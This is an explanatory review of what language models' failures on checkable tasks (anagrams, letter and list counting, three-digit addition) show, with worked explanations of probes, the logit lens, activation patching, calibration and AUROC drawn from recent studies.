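# What language models' failures on easily checked tasks reveal about how they represent their own competence

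## Checkable tasks and four questions about a model's failures

A language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, at each step computing a probability for every possible next piece. Its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, so researchers have looked for signs, in the model's internal computation or in its statements about itself, of whether its answer will be right. Much of this work uses tasks that look trivial: counting the letters in a word, adding two numbers, sorting a list of words, solving an anagram. These are checkable tasks, meaning that a short program can mark any answer right or wrong with certainty.

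### Why researchers choose these tasks

An experiment on failure must label every answer right or wrong, and there are often thousands of answers. Outside checkable tasks, those labels cost money or contain errors. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) compared how twelve models rate their own performance on 38 tasks. They used another language model to grade three tasks with free-text answers, and checked ten of its verdicts by hand on one of them. Grading word unscrambling only requires comparing strings of letters. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of programs that generate reasoning problems, requires every task to allow automatic verification without human judgment.

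A generating program can also supply as many new items as the experiment needs. Any published question may be in a model's training data, along with its answer, and the statistical tools described below need many examples. The program sets the difficulty through a parameter such as word length or the number of digits. The tasks in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) are easy, if tedious, for people, but leading models of that time failed them once the parameters were large enough.

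Researchers who can control a task's difficulty can choose a length at which the model solves, say, half the items. If the model rarely fails, there are few wrong answers to compare with the right ones. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested whether a model's internal states separate its right answers from its wrong answers to the same question. The test was inconclusive on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that the model gets right about 95% of the time.

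Finally, errors on these tasks rarely come from missing knowledge. A model that gives the wrong date for an obscure treaty may never have seen the right one in training, but a model that cannot unscramble "ormf" has seen the word "form" many thousands of times. *ReasoningWeekly* (2025) offers some evidence from word puzzles, many of which involve adding, removing or rearranging letters. On 242 puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 was shown one of its own correct answers beside one of its incorrect ones. It picked the correct answer 90% of the time, and a related model, DeepSeek-V3, did so 80% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. R1 had solved each of these puzzles at least once, so the result is weaker evidence about puzzles it never solved. Still, it fits the view that models often fail to find answers they can recognise.

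### What an exact checker does

The string "ormf" comes from a standard word-unscrambling task that Bhattacharyya and colleagues used. A checker for it applies two tests: the answer must contain the same letters, each the same number of times, and it must be an English word. In the programming language Python this takes one line:

`sorted(answer) == sorted("ormf") and answer in dictionary`

"Fomr" passes the letter test but fails the dictionary test. "Farm" is a word but has the wrong letters. "Form" and "from" pass both tests.

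A fixed answer key can be wrong when a question has more than one right answer. If the key lists only "form", then "from" counts as an error, and the experimenter studies a failure that never happened. *ReSyn* (2026), a system that writes training problems for reasoning models, pairs each question with a verifier rather than the single reference answer most datasets use. The verifier is code that accepts or rejects any candidate answer. Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept any word on a list of right answers.

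The quality of such lists depends on the dictionary used to make them. Hugging Face's *word unscrambling zero shot sampled*, a public sample of these puzzles, accepts both "rock" and "cork" for "rokc", and four words for "nradge": garden, danger, grande and ranged. It also accepts "vsnet" for "esntv". For "engla" it lists angel, angle and "lange" but leaves out "glean", and for "deaerr" it lists "reader" but leaves out "reread". The letter test is exact in every case, but experimenters have to inspect the word list.

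Some checkers also record which rule an answer broke. *TextGames* (2025), a set of text puzzles, returns a separate message for a wrong length, a letter outside the given set, a repeated letter and a string that is not an English word. This helps researchers study failures, because losing track of the letters and inventing a word are different errors.

An exact check can establish whether an answer is correct, but not why. Kirin reran an earlier GSM8K experiment and found that many "wrong" answers were unfinished. With a limit of 224 new tokens (short units of text), 60.6% of answers counted as correct; with 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that a program could parse were correct. A tool trained on the earlier labels would have learned to predict whether an answer would run long.

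### Looking inside the model

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which range from single characters to whole words, and turns each into a list of numbers. A common word is often a single token, so the model receives no explicit list of its letters. This is one reason spelling tasks can be hard for a model that writes good essays.

The lists of numbers then pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in many models. The vector of numbers that the model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the step from one layer to the next, with some details left out, as a sum:

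h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ. Attention (Attn) brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP, a small neural network, transforms each token's vector separately. Each layer adds to a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream, so information from an early layer can persist to the end. After the last layer, an output matrix, W, converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token.

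The logit lens applies that output matrix to the hidden state at an intermediate layer, computing W·h(ℓ), to show which token the model would favour if computation stopped there. For "ormf", it might rank "form" first at layer 20 and another token first at the final layer. Barez and colleagues point out two limits. Intermediate layers may store information in a format that the output matrix cannot read, so the absence of "form" is only weak evidence that the layer doesn't encode it. Even if a token does appear, that shows only that it can be recovered from the hidden state, not that later layers use it.

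A probe is a small classifier or regression that learns to read one piece of information from hidden states; Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method and its shortcomings. To build a probe for failure, a researcher runs the model on several thousand anagrams, saves one hidden state from each run and lets the checker label each answer. The simplest probe then fits a weight for every number in the hidden state and computes

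p(right) = σ(w·h + b)

where w holds the weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher tests the probe on anagrams it has not seen. If it separates right from wrong answers there, the hidden states contain a correctness signal. A pre-generation probe reads the hidden state after the question and before the first token of the answer, when no part of the answer exists yet. Kirin compares a probe to a stethoscope: it picks up something about the computation from outside, and the model itself need not have access to what it picks up.

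Activation patching tests whether the model has such access. The researcher runs the model on "ormf" and on "rokc", then repeats the "ormf" run with one hidden state replaced by its counterpart from the "rokc" run. The effect is the change in some measure of the output, such as the score of "rock" minus the score of "form", between the original and patched "ormf" runs. If the patched model answers "rock", the swapped state carried information that later layers rely on. A narrower version swaps only the component of the hidden state that a probe reads. Amnesic probing, a related method, deletes that component and checks whether behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues warn against reading too much into a null result, because a model may hold the same information in more than one place.

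### Four questions

These tools answer different questions, and much confusion in this field comes from running the questions together.

| Question | Short name | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do the hidden states contain the right answer, even when the output is wrong? | Encoding | Logit lens, or a probe for the answer |
| Can an outside reader tell that the model is about to fail? | Detection | A probe for correctness |
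| Does the model's own computation draw on that information? | Use | Activation patching or deletion |
| Does the model report it when someone asks? | Report | Stated confidence |

The answers to these questions can differ. In an invented example, a model receives 1,000 anagrams and fails on 400. At layer 20, the logit lens ranks the right word first for all 1,000, but later layers replace it with a wrong word in 400 cases. The right answer is encoded at layer 20 every time, so its presence there doesn't distinguish failures from successes, and a probe at that layer may do no better than chance at predicting which anagrams the model will fail.

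Suppose a probe at layer 25 separates the two groups almost perfectly, so detection succeeds. The researcher then swaps the component that this probe reads between solved and unsolved items. If the outputs stay the same, there is no evidence that the model uses the signal, and the component may be a by-product that no later layer reads. If instead the model spells out the letters one by one before answering with the "failure" component in place, and answers at once with the "success" component, the computation does use the signal. But if the model outputs 95% for all 1,000 answers when asked how likely each is to be right, it does not report that signal.

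The reverse dependence does not hold either. A probe may detect a coming failure even when the right word appears nowhere in the hidden states. A model may report low confidence on twelve-letter anagrams because its training text describes long anagrams as hard, without drawing on any signal about its own computation. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10 after answering. They examine only how well the ratings predict failure and leave open whether the ratings reflect self-monitoring.

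### Calibration and AUROC

How well a rating predicts failure depends on the measure used. Stated confidence is the probability of being right that a model gives, in words or figures, when asked. Many papers call it verbalized confidence. Calibration is how closely the average stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

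If a model solves six of ten anagrams, there are 6 × 4 = 24 ways to pair a solved anagram with an unsolved one. AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the solved one has the higher score.

| Stated confidence | Average | Gap to 60% accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every item | 90% | 30 points too high | 0.5 |
| 95% on the solved, 85% on the unsolved | 91% | 31 points too high | 1.0 |
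| 60% on every item | 60% | none | 0.5 |

The model that always outputs 90% ties all 24 pairs. The model that outputs 95% and 85% orders all 24 correctly, though it is slightly more overconfident on average. Its figures are badly wrong as probabilities, but a user who has noticed the pattern can recheck every answer below 90% and catch all four failures. The model that always outputs 60% is perfectly calibrated on this set, but its figures don't help the user choose which answers to recheck. Rescaling can repair the 95/85 model by mapping its two figures to 100% and 0%, but it can't make a constant figure separate correct answers from failures.

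Bhattacharyya and colleagues also measure the two properties separately. Along with AUROC, they use the Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). They split it into calibration error and resolution, which measures how far the ratings sort items into groups with different success rates. In the example above, the constant 90% has a calibration error of 0.3² = 0.09 and a resolution of zero. The 95/85 model has a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.85², about 0.29, and a resolution of 0.24, the highest possible when six answers in ten are right. A paper that reports only that a model is overconfident therefore doesn't show whether its confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones. The same measures apply to probes, which most papers judge by AUROC.

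### The objection to probes

A probe may reach a high AUROC by learning the task itself, rather than by reading the model's representation of its own coming failure. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) raises this standard objection to probes. If the hidden states preserve the whole input, a strong enough probe with enough training data can compute anything that follows from the input. A probe that reads the sum of two numbers from hidden states may have done the addition itself. A probe that predicts failure on anagrams may have worked out the word's length and rarity, and learned that the model often fails on long, rare words.

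Their remedy was a control task with random labels. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word occurred. These tags have no basis in the language, so a probe can learn them only by memorising them. A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums of the numbers in the hidden state, reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with its own hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between real and control accuracy, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other, although the two were almost equally accurate on the real task.

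The result is the main argument for simple probes. Cutting the stronger probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points while barely reducing its accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably help. Barez and colleagues also advise using simple probes where possible, and being cautious when a linear probe fails but a more complex one succeeds.

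Control labels can also test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. The paper therefore also trains control probes on success labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. The same design works for anagrams. If the right and wrong marks are shuffled among words of equal length, any advantage the real probe has over the control comes from something other than length.

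Control tasks can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that extracts information with prompts and finds that it scores 74.48% on a random-tag control, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared. Other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the control's assumption that hidden states have nothing to contribute when labels are random. Selectivity is safest to use for comparing similar probes on the same data.

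Testing on unfamiliar material is a stricter safeguard. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examines probes that flag malicious requests. On the model Gemma-3-4b-it, a probe that scored 99.6% on data like its training set scored only 29.5% and 34.2% on two other collections of malicious requests. For checkable tasks, the equivalent is to train on five-letter anagrams and test on eight-letter ones, or to train on anagrams and test on sorting. Even within one type of item, the split between training and test data needs care. Kirin found that some earlier results were inflated because each source item had produced several rows, and a random split had put rows from the same item in both the training and test data. Kirin now keeps everything derived from one question on the same side of the split.

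The remaining guard is to compare the probe with a simple method that has no access to hidden states. *False Sense of Security* compares its probes with a classifier that counts short word sequences. Kirin uses surface features such as answer length and the probability the model assigned to its own tokens. Kirin's probe picked correct answers out of several finished candidates more often than chance, but surface features did about as well, so the hidden states added little on that task. Question difficulty could also explain a probe's success, since a probe that recognises hard questions will predict many failures without detecting anything about the model.

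## Counting letters and list items

A letter count can be checked with one line of Python, such as `"strawberry".count("r")`, which returns 3. Yet language models miscounted letters even when they already did well on much harder tasks. Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, asked nine models how often a given letter occurs in each of 500 English words. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, was right 82.4% of the time. The other eight were open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They scored between 27% and 61%, and seven of them did better on GSM8K math problems.

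Research on how language models count internally has mostly addressed the encoding question, which is whether the hidden states contain the right count when the output is wrong. The answer also bears on the other three questions, because a model that never forms the count has nothing to compare its output with.

### Does tokenization hide the letters?

The usual explanation for miscounted letters is tokenization: a model receives "strawberry" as a few chunks, not as ten letters. The chunks nevertheless determine the count. Put end to end they spell the word, so every r lies in exactly one of them. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves the general rule that a word's count is the sum of its tokens' counts. If a tokenizer cuts the word into "straw" and "berry", then

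r's in "strawberry" = r's in "straw" + r's in "berry" = 1 + 2 = 3

A model has a finite vocabulary, so it could in principle store the number of r's in every token and add them up. Only experiments can show whether models do this.

When Xu and Ma made each letter of the word a separate token, letter-counting accuracy stayed about the same or fell. Models rarely see words in this form during training, so the unfamiliar format could have cancelled a benefit from separating the letters. The format can't be a severe handicap, though, because the same models lost little accuracy when they classified film reviews written out letter by letter.

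In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) tested seven models on 175,000 unaltered strings of 4 to 10 characters from a text collection. Averaged over the models, the correlation between a correct letter count and the number of tokens in the word was only −0.05, compared with −0.21 for the word's length and −0.31 for the true count. Tokenization mattered more when models had to give a letter's position. On those questions, the errors of GPT-4o, the best of the seven, correlated most strongly with the length of the token containing the letter. Long tokens seem to obscure the order of letters more than their number.

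In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) found lower accuracy on words that split into more tokens. But such words also tend to be longer, and based on Uzan and Pinter's figures, length seems to matter more than token count.

### Letter counts in the hidden states

Datta and colleagues then looked for the count inside the models. They gave each model an unfinished sentence such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as its answer. The 10,000 prompts were split evenly among the answers 1, 2 and 3. The models came from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families and had 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each came in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which was further trained to follow requests.

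The base models scored close to 33%, the rate for guessing. Gemma and Qwen mostly answered "1" whatever the word, and Llama spread its answers almost evenly over the three counts. The test set had equal numbers of each answer, so both habits score about a third without any counting. The instruction-tuned models reached around 40%, and most of them alternated between "1" and "2". Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct did slightly better than the rest while still mostly answering "1". The paper attributes the preference for "1" to the fact that letters often appear only once in natural words, but that pattern can't help on a balanced set.

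Linear probes, however, could often read the letter counts from the models' activations. For each letter, Datta and colleagues grouped words from Wiktionary, an online dictionary, by how often the letter occurs, with 1,000 words for each count, including zero. They trained a probe at every layer to predict the count. On individual tokens, the probes for Qwen2.5-3B were right more than 90% of the time in the early layers. At the last token of the word, where a probe has to give the total for the whole word, accuracy was above 80% in most layers of all the models. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%. Information about the letters therefore survives tokenization, and the total can be read at the end of the word, but some of this information does not reach the end of the prompt.

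These percentages have to be compared with chance accuracy, which varies by letter. A letter that rarely repeats may have only two groups of words, with counts of 0 and 1, so guessing would score 50%. Datta and colleagues also state that the correct count remains readable when the model's answer is wrong, but they don't report accuracy separately for those cases.

They trained no control probes of the kind that Hewitt and Liang proposed, in which every word gets a random label. They argue that these controls are unnecessary because no word appears in both the training and the test data. A probe could memorise random labels for the training words, but that would not help it predict the labels of new words, so the control would score at chance by design. This argument answers the concern that the probe memorised words.

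Other shortcuts remain possible. The split separates whole words, so an ending such as "ness" can occur on both sides, and a probe can learn that words with this ending contain at least two s's. Long words also contain more of most letters, so a probe that detects length will beat guessing. The test on individual tokens is less vulnerable to the first shortcut because the researchers kept each token on one side of the split. For whole words, a control that shuffled counts among words with the same length and last token would have shown how much these shortcuts contribute.

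Even a probe without these shortcuts may do the adding itself, because a word's count is a sum over its tokens and a linear probe computes weighted sums. The probe's success shows that the count is easy to compute from the hidden state, but not that the model has computed it.

### Lists of 3 to 15 items

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) tested counting of list items instead of letters. They gave the same 1,300 prompts to seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a list in brackets and an instruction to give the number of items as a single integer. The lists had 3 to 15 items and came in five kinds: common English words, rare English words, words from one other language, words from several languages, and random strings of consonants and digits. There were 20 lists for each combination of length and kind.

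The models failed in different ways, which suggests that the trouble did not lie in the input. On common words, Qwen 2.5-32B counted every ten-item list correctly but only 5% of the eleven-item lists. For 12, 13, 14 and 15 items its accuracy was 75%, 25%, 85% and 0%. It tended to answer 12 for a list of 11 and 14 for a list of 15. Gemma 2-27B also favoured even numbers. OLMo 2-32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, concentrated its errors on a few mid-sized numbers, and Llama 3.1-70B almost always counted too low. Given 40 wrong answers from one model, a classifier identified the model 93% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

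The random strings tested the tokenization account's prediction that items with more tokens are harder to count. They used about four times as many tokens per item as common words did, yet all seven models counted them more accurately, by 7 to 24 percentage points. But random strings are also easier to tell apart, which may have helped.

For the probes, Ait Hou and colleagues used 520 lists of common words, 40 of each length. They recorded the last layer's hidden state at the position where the answer begins, fitted a linear regression to predict the true count from it, and rounded the output to the nearest integer. They scored the probe only on lists left out of its training data.

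| Model | Model right | Probe right | Probe right when model is wrong | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 57.5% | 92.7% | 89.1% | nearby even number |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 70.4% | 92.3% | 85.1% | nearby even number |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 88.7% | 95.8% | 86.4% | weaker form of the same |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 40.2% | 93.5% | 93.3% | nearby even number |
| Gemma 2-27B | 39.2% | 91.9% | 90.2% | nearby even number |
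| OLMo 2-32B | 30.2% | 96.2% | 95.3% | a few mid-sized numbers |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 46.5% | 97.9% | 96.4% | too low |

OLMo 2-32B shows how easily such results mislead. On 346 of the 520 lists, or 66.5%, the probe had the right count and the model gave a wrong one. This looks like a large store of right answers that the model fails to express. But the probe is right 96.2% of the time and the model is wrong 69.8% of the time. If the two were entirely unrelated, they would still coincide in

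0.962 × 0.698 = 0.671

or about 67% of cases. In fact the overlap had hardly any room to vary. Given those two rates, it can't be lower than 96.2 + 69.8 − 100 = 66.0%, or higher than 69.8%. In all seven models, the observed overlap lies within two percentage points of the product, and Ait Hou and colleagues warn that it is therefore not evidence of a special hidden count.

The informative figure is the probe's accuracy on just the lists the model got wrong. OLMo failed on 363 lists, and the probe recovered the true count for 346 of them (95.3%). Across the seven models, this accuracy ranges from 85% to 96%. Probes trained with the true counts shuffled among the lists score about 7%, close to the one in thirteen expected from guessing. Always naming the most common true count among a model's errors would score 11% to 26%. The true count is thus readable in most failures, and a model's high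 success rate on other lists cannot explain this result.

Ait Hou and colleagues trained another probe to predict the number the model was about to output. When the model's answer was wrong, this probe identified that number only 40% to 76% of the time. A linear probe thus recovers the true count from the last layer more easily than the wrong answer the model is about to give. The contrast is clearest for Qwen and weaker for OLMo and Llama.

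The probes do not reveal a general scale of number. When Ait Hou and colleagues trained one on Qwen 2.5-32B with lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15, it was wrong every time, predicting about 10 for every list. The probes may also be reading prompt length instead of the number of items. In the common-word lists that the paper prints as examples, each item is one token, so the number of items equals the list's length in tokens. A probe could therefore score just as well if the hidden state reflected only prompt length. Lists whose items vary in token count can separate the two explanations, but Ait Hou and colleagues applied the trained probe to other kinds of list in only one model, Qwen 2.5-32B.

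### Do late layers suppress the count?

Suppose that the right count is present. Something must then stop it from reaching the output, and Datta and colleagues place the loss in the last layers. They apply the logit lens to about 100 prompts that a model answers wrongly and compute, at each depth,

Δp = P(observed) − P(correct)

where P(observed) is the probability of the wrong digit that the model finally outputs. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP of the second-to-last layer widens this gap by about 4 percentage points, the attention of the last layer by 9 and its MLP by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP accounts for almost the whole effect, about 7.5 points. Datta and colleagues call these components a negative circuit, because they lower the standing of the right answer. They report a similar profile in the larger and the instruction-tuned models.

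Part of this result follows from the choice of prompts. The model answered every prompt incorrectly, so the gap has to end above zero. The gap also has to open late, because no digits appear in the lens early on. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, tested five small Llama and Qwen models and found that the lens first favoured a digit at 75% of the network's depth or later. A late rise in the gap shows where the wrong digit takes the lead, but not that the right digit was ahead before.

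Datta and colleagues also used activation patching. They paired prompts with different answers, such as the a's in "apple" (one) and the p's in "apple" (two). They inserted hidden states from the first, "clean" prompt one at a time into a run on the second, "corrupted" prompt. The measure Δ is the score of the clean prompt's right digit minus the average score of its two strongest rivals, and the effect of a patch is

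restored = (Δpatched − Δcorrupted) / (Δclean − Δcorrupted)

If Δ is 2 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after the patch, the patch has restored 1.5/3, or 50%, of the preference for the clean answer. A negative percentage means the patch pushed the model further from that answer.

The effects of individual attention layers were small, below 5%, and scattered over many layers, so the models seem to have no dedicated route from the word to the answer. One attention head (one of the parallel units within an attention layer) in Qwen2.5-3B had an effect of about −10% to −15%. Datta and colleagues take this as support for late suppression and describe the head as part of the final layer, but they label it layer 32, and the model has 36 layers. They also kept only pairs in which the clean run favoured the right digit. The patching therefore shows more about how these models behave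 when they lean towards the right answer than about how they fail.

Ait Hou and colleagues have better evidence that models initially favor the right answer and then switch to a wrong one. For lists of 11, 13 and 15 items that the models had miscounted, they supplied the leading "1" and used the logit lens to track the prediction of the second digit across layers. In Qwen 2.5-14B, Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 2-27B, the right digit scored higher than the wrong one in intermediate layers, and the wrong digit overtook it only in late layers.

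They then tried to undo the change by multiplying the output of one late MLP by −0.5. In Qwen 2.5-32B, the best choice of layer corrected six of eight sample failures. Because that layer was chosen for its results on the same eight cases, they ran a second test on all the failures on odd-length lists, choosing the layer on a random half and measuring its effect on the other half. The share of corrected answers fell to 20%, compared with 25% in Qwen 2.5-14B and 5.5% in Gemma 2-27B, which had reached about 69% on eight cases. In Qwen 2.5-32B, the change corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. Qwen and Gemma make the same kind of error, but the same repair affects them very differently and doesn't uncover a reliable count in either.

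Venkatesh's argument for a single cause uses an even simpler task, counting how often "apple" appears in a row of ten apples separated by spaces. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, and Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly. In each of the three failing models, the logit lens showed that an MLP at about 85% to 93% of the network's depth set the wrong answer. In Llama-3.2-1B, this is the MLP of layer 14. The lens's top number is 12 before that layer and after its attention step, then 8 after the MLP.

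The error occurs only under narrow conditions. Llama-3.2-1B also answered 8 for ten copies of "cat", "the" or "X", but it answered correctly for ten copies of the digit 1 or 0. Llama-3.2-3B counted the apples correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated them. This suggests a learned habit tied to one format, because a general inability to count ten things would not depend on the separator.

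For Llama-3.2-1B, the logit-lens readings don't support Venkatesh's description of the MLP as overwriting a correct count. The number that enters layer 14 is 12 whether the list has 8 words or 15, so the MLP replaces one fixed number with another. Setting the MLP's output to zero never corrected a wrong answer. With ten apples the model still answered 8, and with twelve or fifteen it switched from 8 to 16. The evidence for overwriting is stronger in Llama-3.2-3B. When Venkatesh replaced the output of one late MLP with its average over lists of different words, the model gave the right count for 8, 9 and 11 apples and missed by one for 10, 12 and 15.

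The claim that the model overwrites a correct count rests on probes, which are weaker evidence than their scores suggest. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probes' predictions explain over 99% of the variation in the true counts (R² above 0.99) from the first layer on. But Venkatesh trained and tested the probes on 13 prompts, one for each count from 3 to 15. Every word was a single token, so the count again equals the length of the list in tokens.

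### Count directions and the rows for digits

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, gives an account in which no layer needs to overwrite anything. The output matrix W has one row for each token, and a token's score is the product of its row w and the final hidden state h. Suppose that the hidden state moves along some direction c as the count grows. A movement of size a changes a digit's score from w·h to

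w·(h + a·c) = w·h + a(w·c)

If c is perpendicular to the row, w·c is zero and the score doesn't change. A probe could read the count perfectly even when the count has no influence on which digit scores highest.

Garcia tested this mainly on Qwen3-8B, giving it passages that mention cats among other animals and asking for the number of cats. Probes recovered the count with an R² of up to 0.997. Garcia then measured the cosine between each probe's direction and the rows for number tokens. The cosine is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Its absolute value was at most 0.032 at every layer and 0.016 on average.

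Values this small are normal in a space with so many dimensions. Hidden states in Qwen3-8B have 4,096 numbers, and the cosine between two random directions in such a space has a root mean square of 1/√4096 = 1/64, or about 0.016, and an average absolute value of about 0.012. The count direction is thus about as unrelated to the digit rows as a random direction would be. Garcia usefully compares it with a probe for the token that the model is about to output. That probe's direction has a cosine of 0.115 with the output rows, which shows that information the model does express can be clearly aligned with those rows.

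Other results in the same paper suggest that the cosine doesn't explain the failures. On more varied, everyday counting questions in a chat format, Qwen3-8B was right 88.7% of the time, and the average cosine was still 0.015. If the cosine is the same when the model succeeds, it can't explain why the model fails. The cosine also depends on the method used to find the direction. Two other methods gave 0.038 and 0.040, about three times the random level.

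Garcia's main intervention was to retrain only the nine rows of the output matrix for the digits 1 to 9, a total of 36,864 numbers. When the model had to choose among the nine digits, its accuracy on the cat questions rose from 13.7% to 60.7%. In free generation, where it could write any token, the retrained model scored 0%.

The two results are consistent because in free generation the digits compete with about 152,000 other tokens. The model tends to begin with words such as "Let's see, I need to count", and the nine new rows don't affect the scores of those words. When Garcia allowed the repaired model to generate only digits, accuracy returned to 59.2%. The repair shows that the final hidden state contains usable information about the count. But training nine output rows on counting examples amounts to training a nine-way linear probe and installing it in the model, so the repair's success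 mostly confirms what the other probes had shown and is only weak evidence that misaligned rows caused the original errors.

Retraining part of the attention mechanism worked better, reaching 83.1% accuracy in free generation. Garcia reads this as a sign that the count also needs better routing through the earlier layers. In a single run on the cat questions, however, retraining only the MLPs reached 96.0%, even though the logit lens still ranked the right digit around 3,400th in the vocabulary. A model can evidently learn to count without the alignment the theory requires.

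The size of the failure itself depends heavily on how one asks. All the figures below are for Qwen3-8B without any repair.

| Prompt and scoring | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt, up to 15 tokens of free text | 0.1% |
| Format of the main comparison, free text | 7.2% |
| Format of the main comparison, forced choice among nine digits | 13.7% |
| Plain prompt, first integer within 8 tokens | 38.8% |
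| Varied everyday questions in chat format, first integer within 15 tokens | 88.7% |

Garcia warns against comparing the rows directly, since they differ in several respects. Still, no single number describes how well this model counts. In one chat-format test, only 22% of first tokens were the right digit, because the model began with a marker that opens its reasoning. When it was allowed to continue, its accuracy reached 91%. Scoring only the first token makes a model appear unable to count when it has not yet started to answer.

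### From an encoded count to an expected failure

Most of the models in this work are small and answer without reasoning first. Datta and colleagues, Garcia, and Venkatesh tested models with between 0.4 and 14 billion parameters. Ait Hou and colleagues went up to 72 billion and included one reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was still biased toward even numbers. Making three of their models list the items before giving a number helped far more, raising accuracy to between 97% and 100%. Xu and Ma likewise found that GPT-4o solved all their counting tasks once it reasoned step by step. The internal failures described here therefore occur when models answer immediately, and they are weak evidence of how current frontier models count.

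The four studies also leave open whether models detect their own counting errors. All of them train probes to read the count, and none trains a probe to predict whether the answer will be right. If a model outputs 12 for a list of eleven items, a probe may still read 11 from the hidden state, but that doesn't show that the model represents the conflict between the two numbers. A researcher could decode both numbers and flag the mismatch, as detectors built for addition do. For the model to detect the error, it would have to compare the numbers internally or have some other internal trace that distinguishes this case from one where the list does have twelve items.

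Garcia comes closest to finding such a trace. On prompts that Qwen3-8B answered correctly, the logit lens favoured the right number in an average of 15.5 of 36 layers, against 2.4 on prompts it got wrong. But counting those layers requires knowing the right number, and Garcia did not test whether agreement among the layers on any number, right or wrong, would predict success.

A probe for failure would also have to do more than recognise hard questions. Because Qwen 2.5-32B gets almost every eleven-item list of common words wrong and every ten-item list right, a probe could predict most of these errors from the count alone. Researchers would have to compare right and wrong answers to lists of the same length, and the Qwen results for ten and eleven items allow few such comparisons. None of the four studies makes that comparison or asks the models how confident they are.

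## Three-digit addition

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained a probe to predict errors in addition, which none of the counting studies did for counting. Their detector reads two digits from one hidden state, the one the model is about to write and the one it should write, and predicts an error if they differ. The detector is separate from the model and leaves its weights unchanged, whereas other researchers have trained models to predict their own accuracy on arithmetic.

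### Why the first digit goes wrong

The main experiments use the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2 billion parameters and 26 layers. Given two solved examples, the model adds two three-digit numbers whose total is below 1,000. Gemma's tokenizer makes each digit a separate token, so the model writes the hundreds digit first.

People adding on paper work from right to left, so they have every carry before they reach the hundreds. A language model writes the hundreds digit first, so it has to anticipate the carry. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that models look only one digit ahead. That is enough for 652 + 185, because the tens add up to 13. In 652 + 149 the tens add up to 9, so the model would also need the ones (2 + 9 = 11) to determine that the answer starts with 8 and not 7. Looking one digit ahead works fairly well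 for adding two numbers but fails when there are more.

Gemma got 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong, or 1.04%. All but one of these errors had a wrong hundreds digit, while only 16% had a wrong ones digit. Sun and colleagues therefore focused their probes on the hundreds digit. They used 800 sums, balanced between right and wrong answers and across hundreds digits from 2 to 9, training the probes on 560 and testing them on the other 240. Every probe used the hidden state at the equals sign, the last token before the answer.

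### Reading a digit as an angle

In late layers, the hidden states cluster by hundreds digit, and the clusters lie roughly on a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a circle stretched along a line, and proposed that the models add by rotating it. On a circle with ten digits spaced 36 degrees apart, a 36-degree rotation moves from 7, at 252 degrees, to 8, at 288 degrees.

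Sun and colleagues built a circular probe to match this layout. It learns two directions, w₁ and w₂, and computes

θ = atan2(w₁·h, w₂·h)

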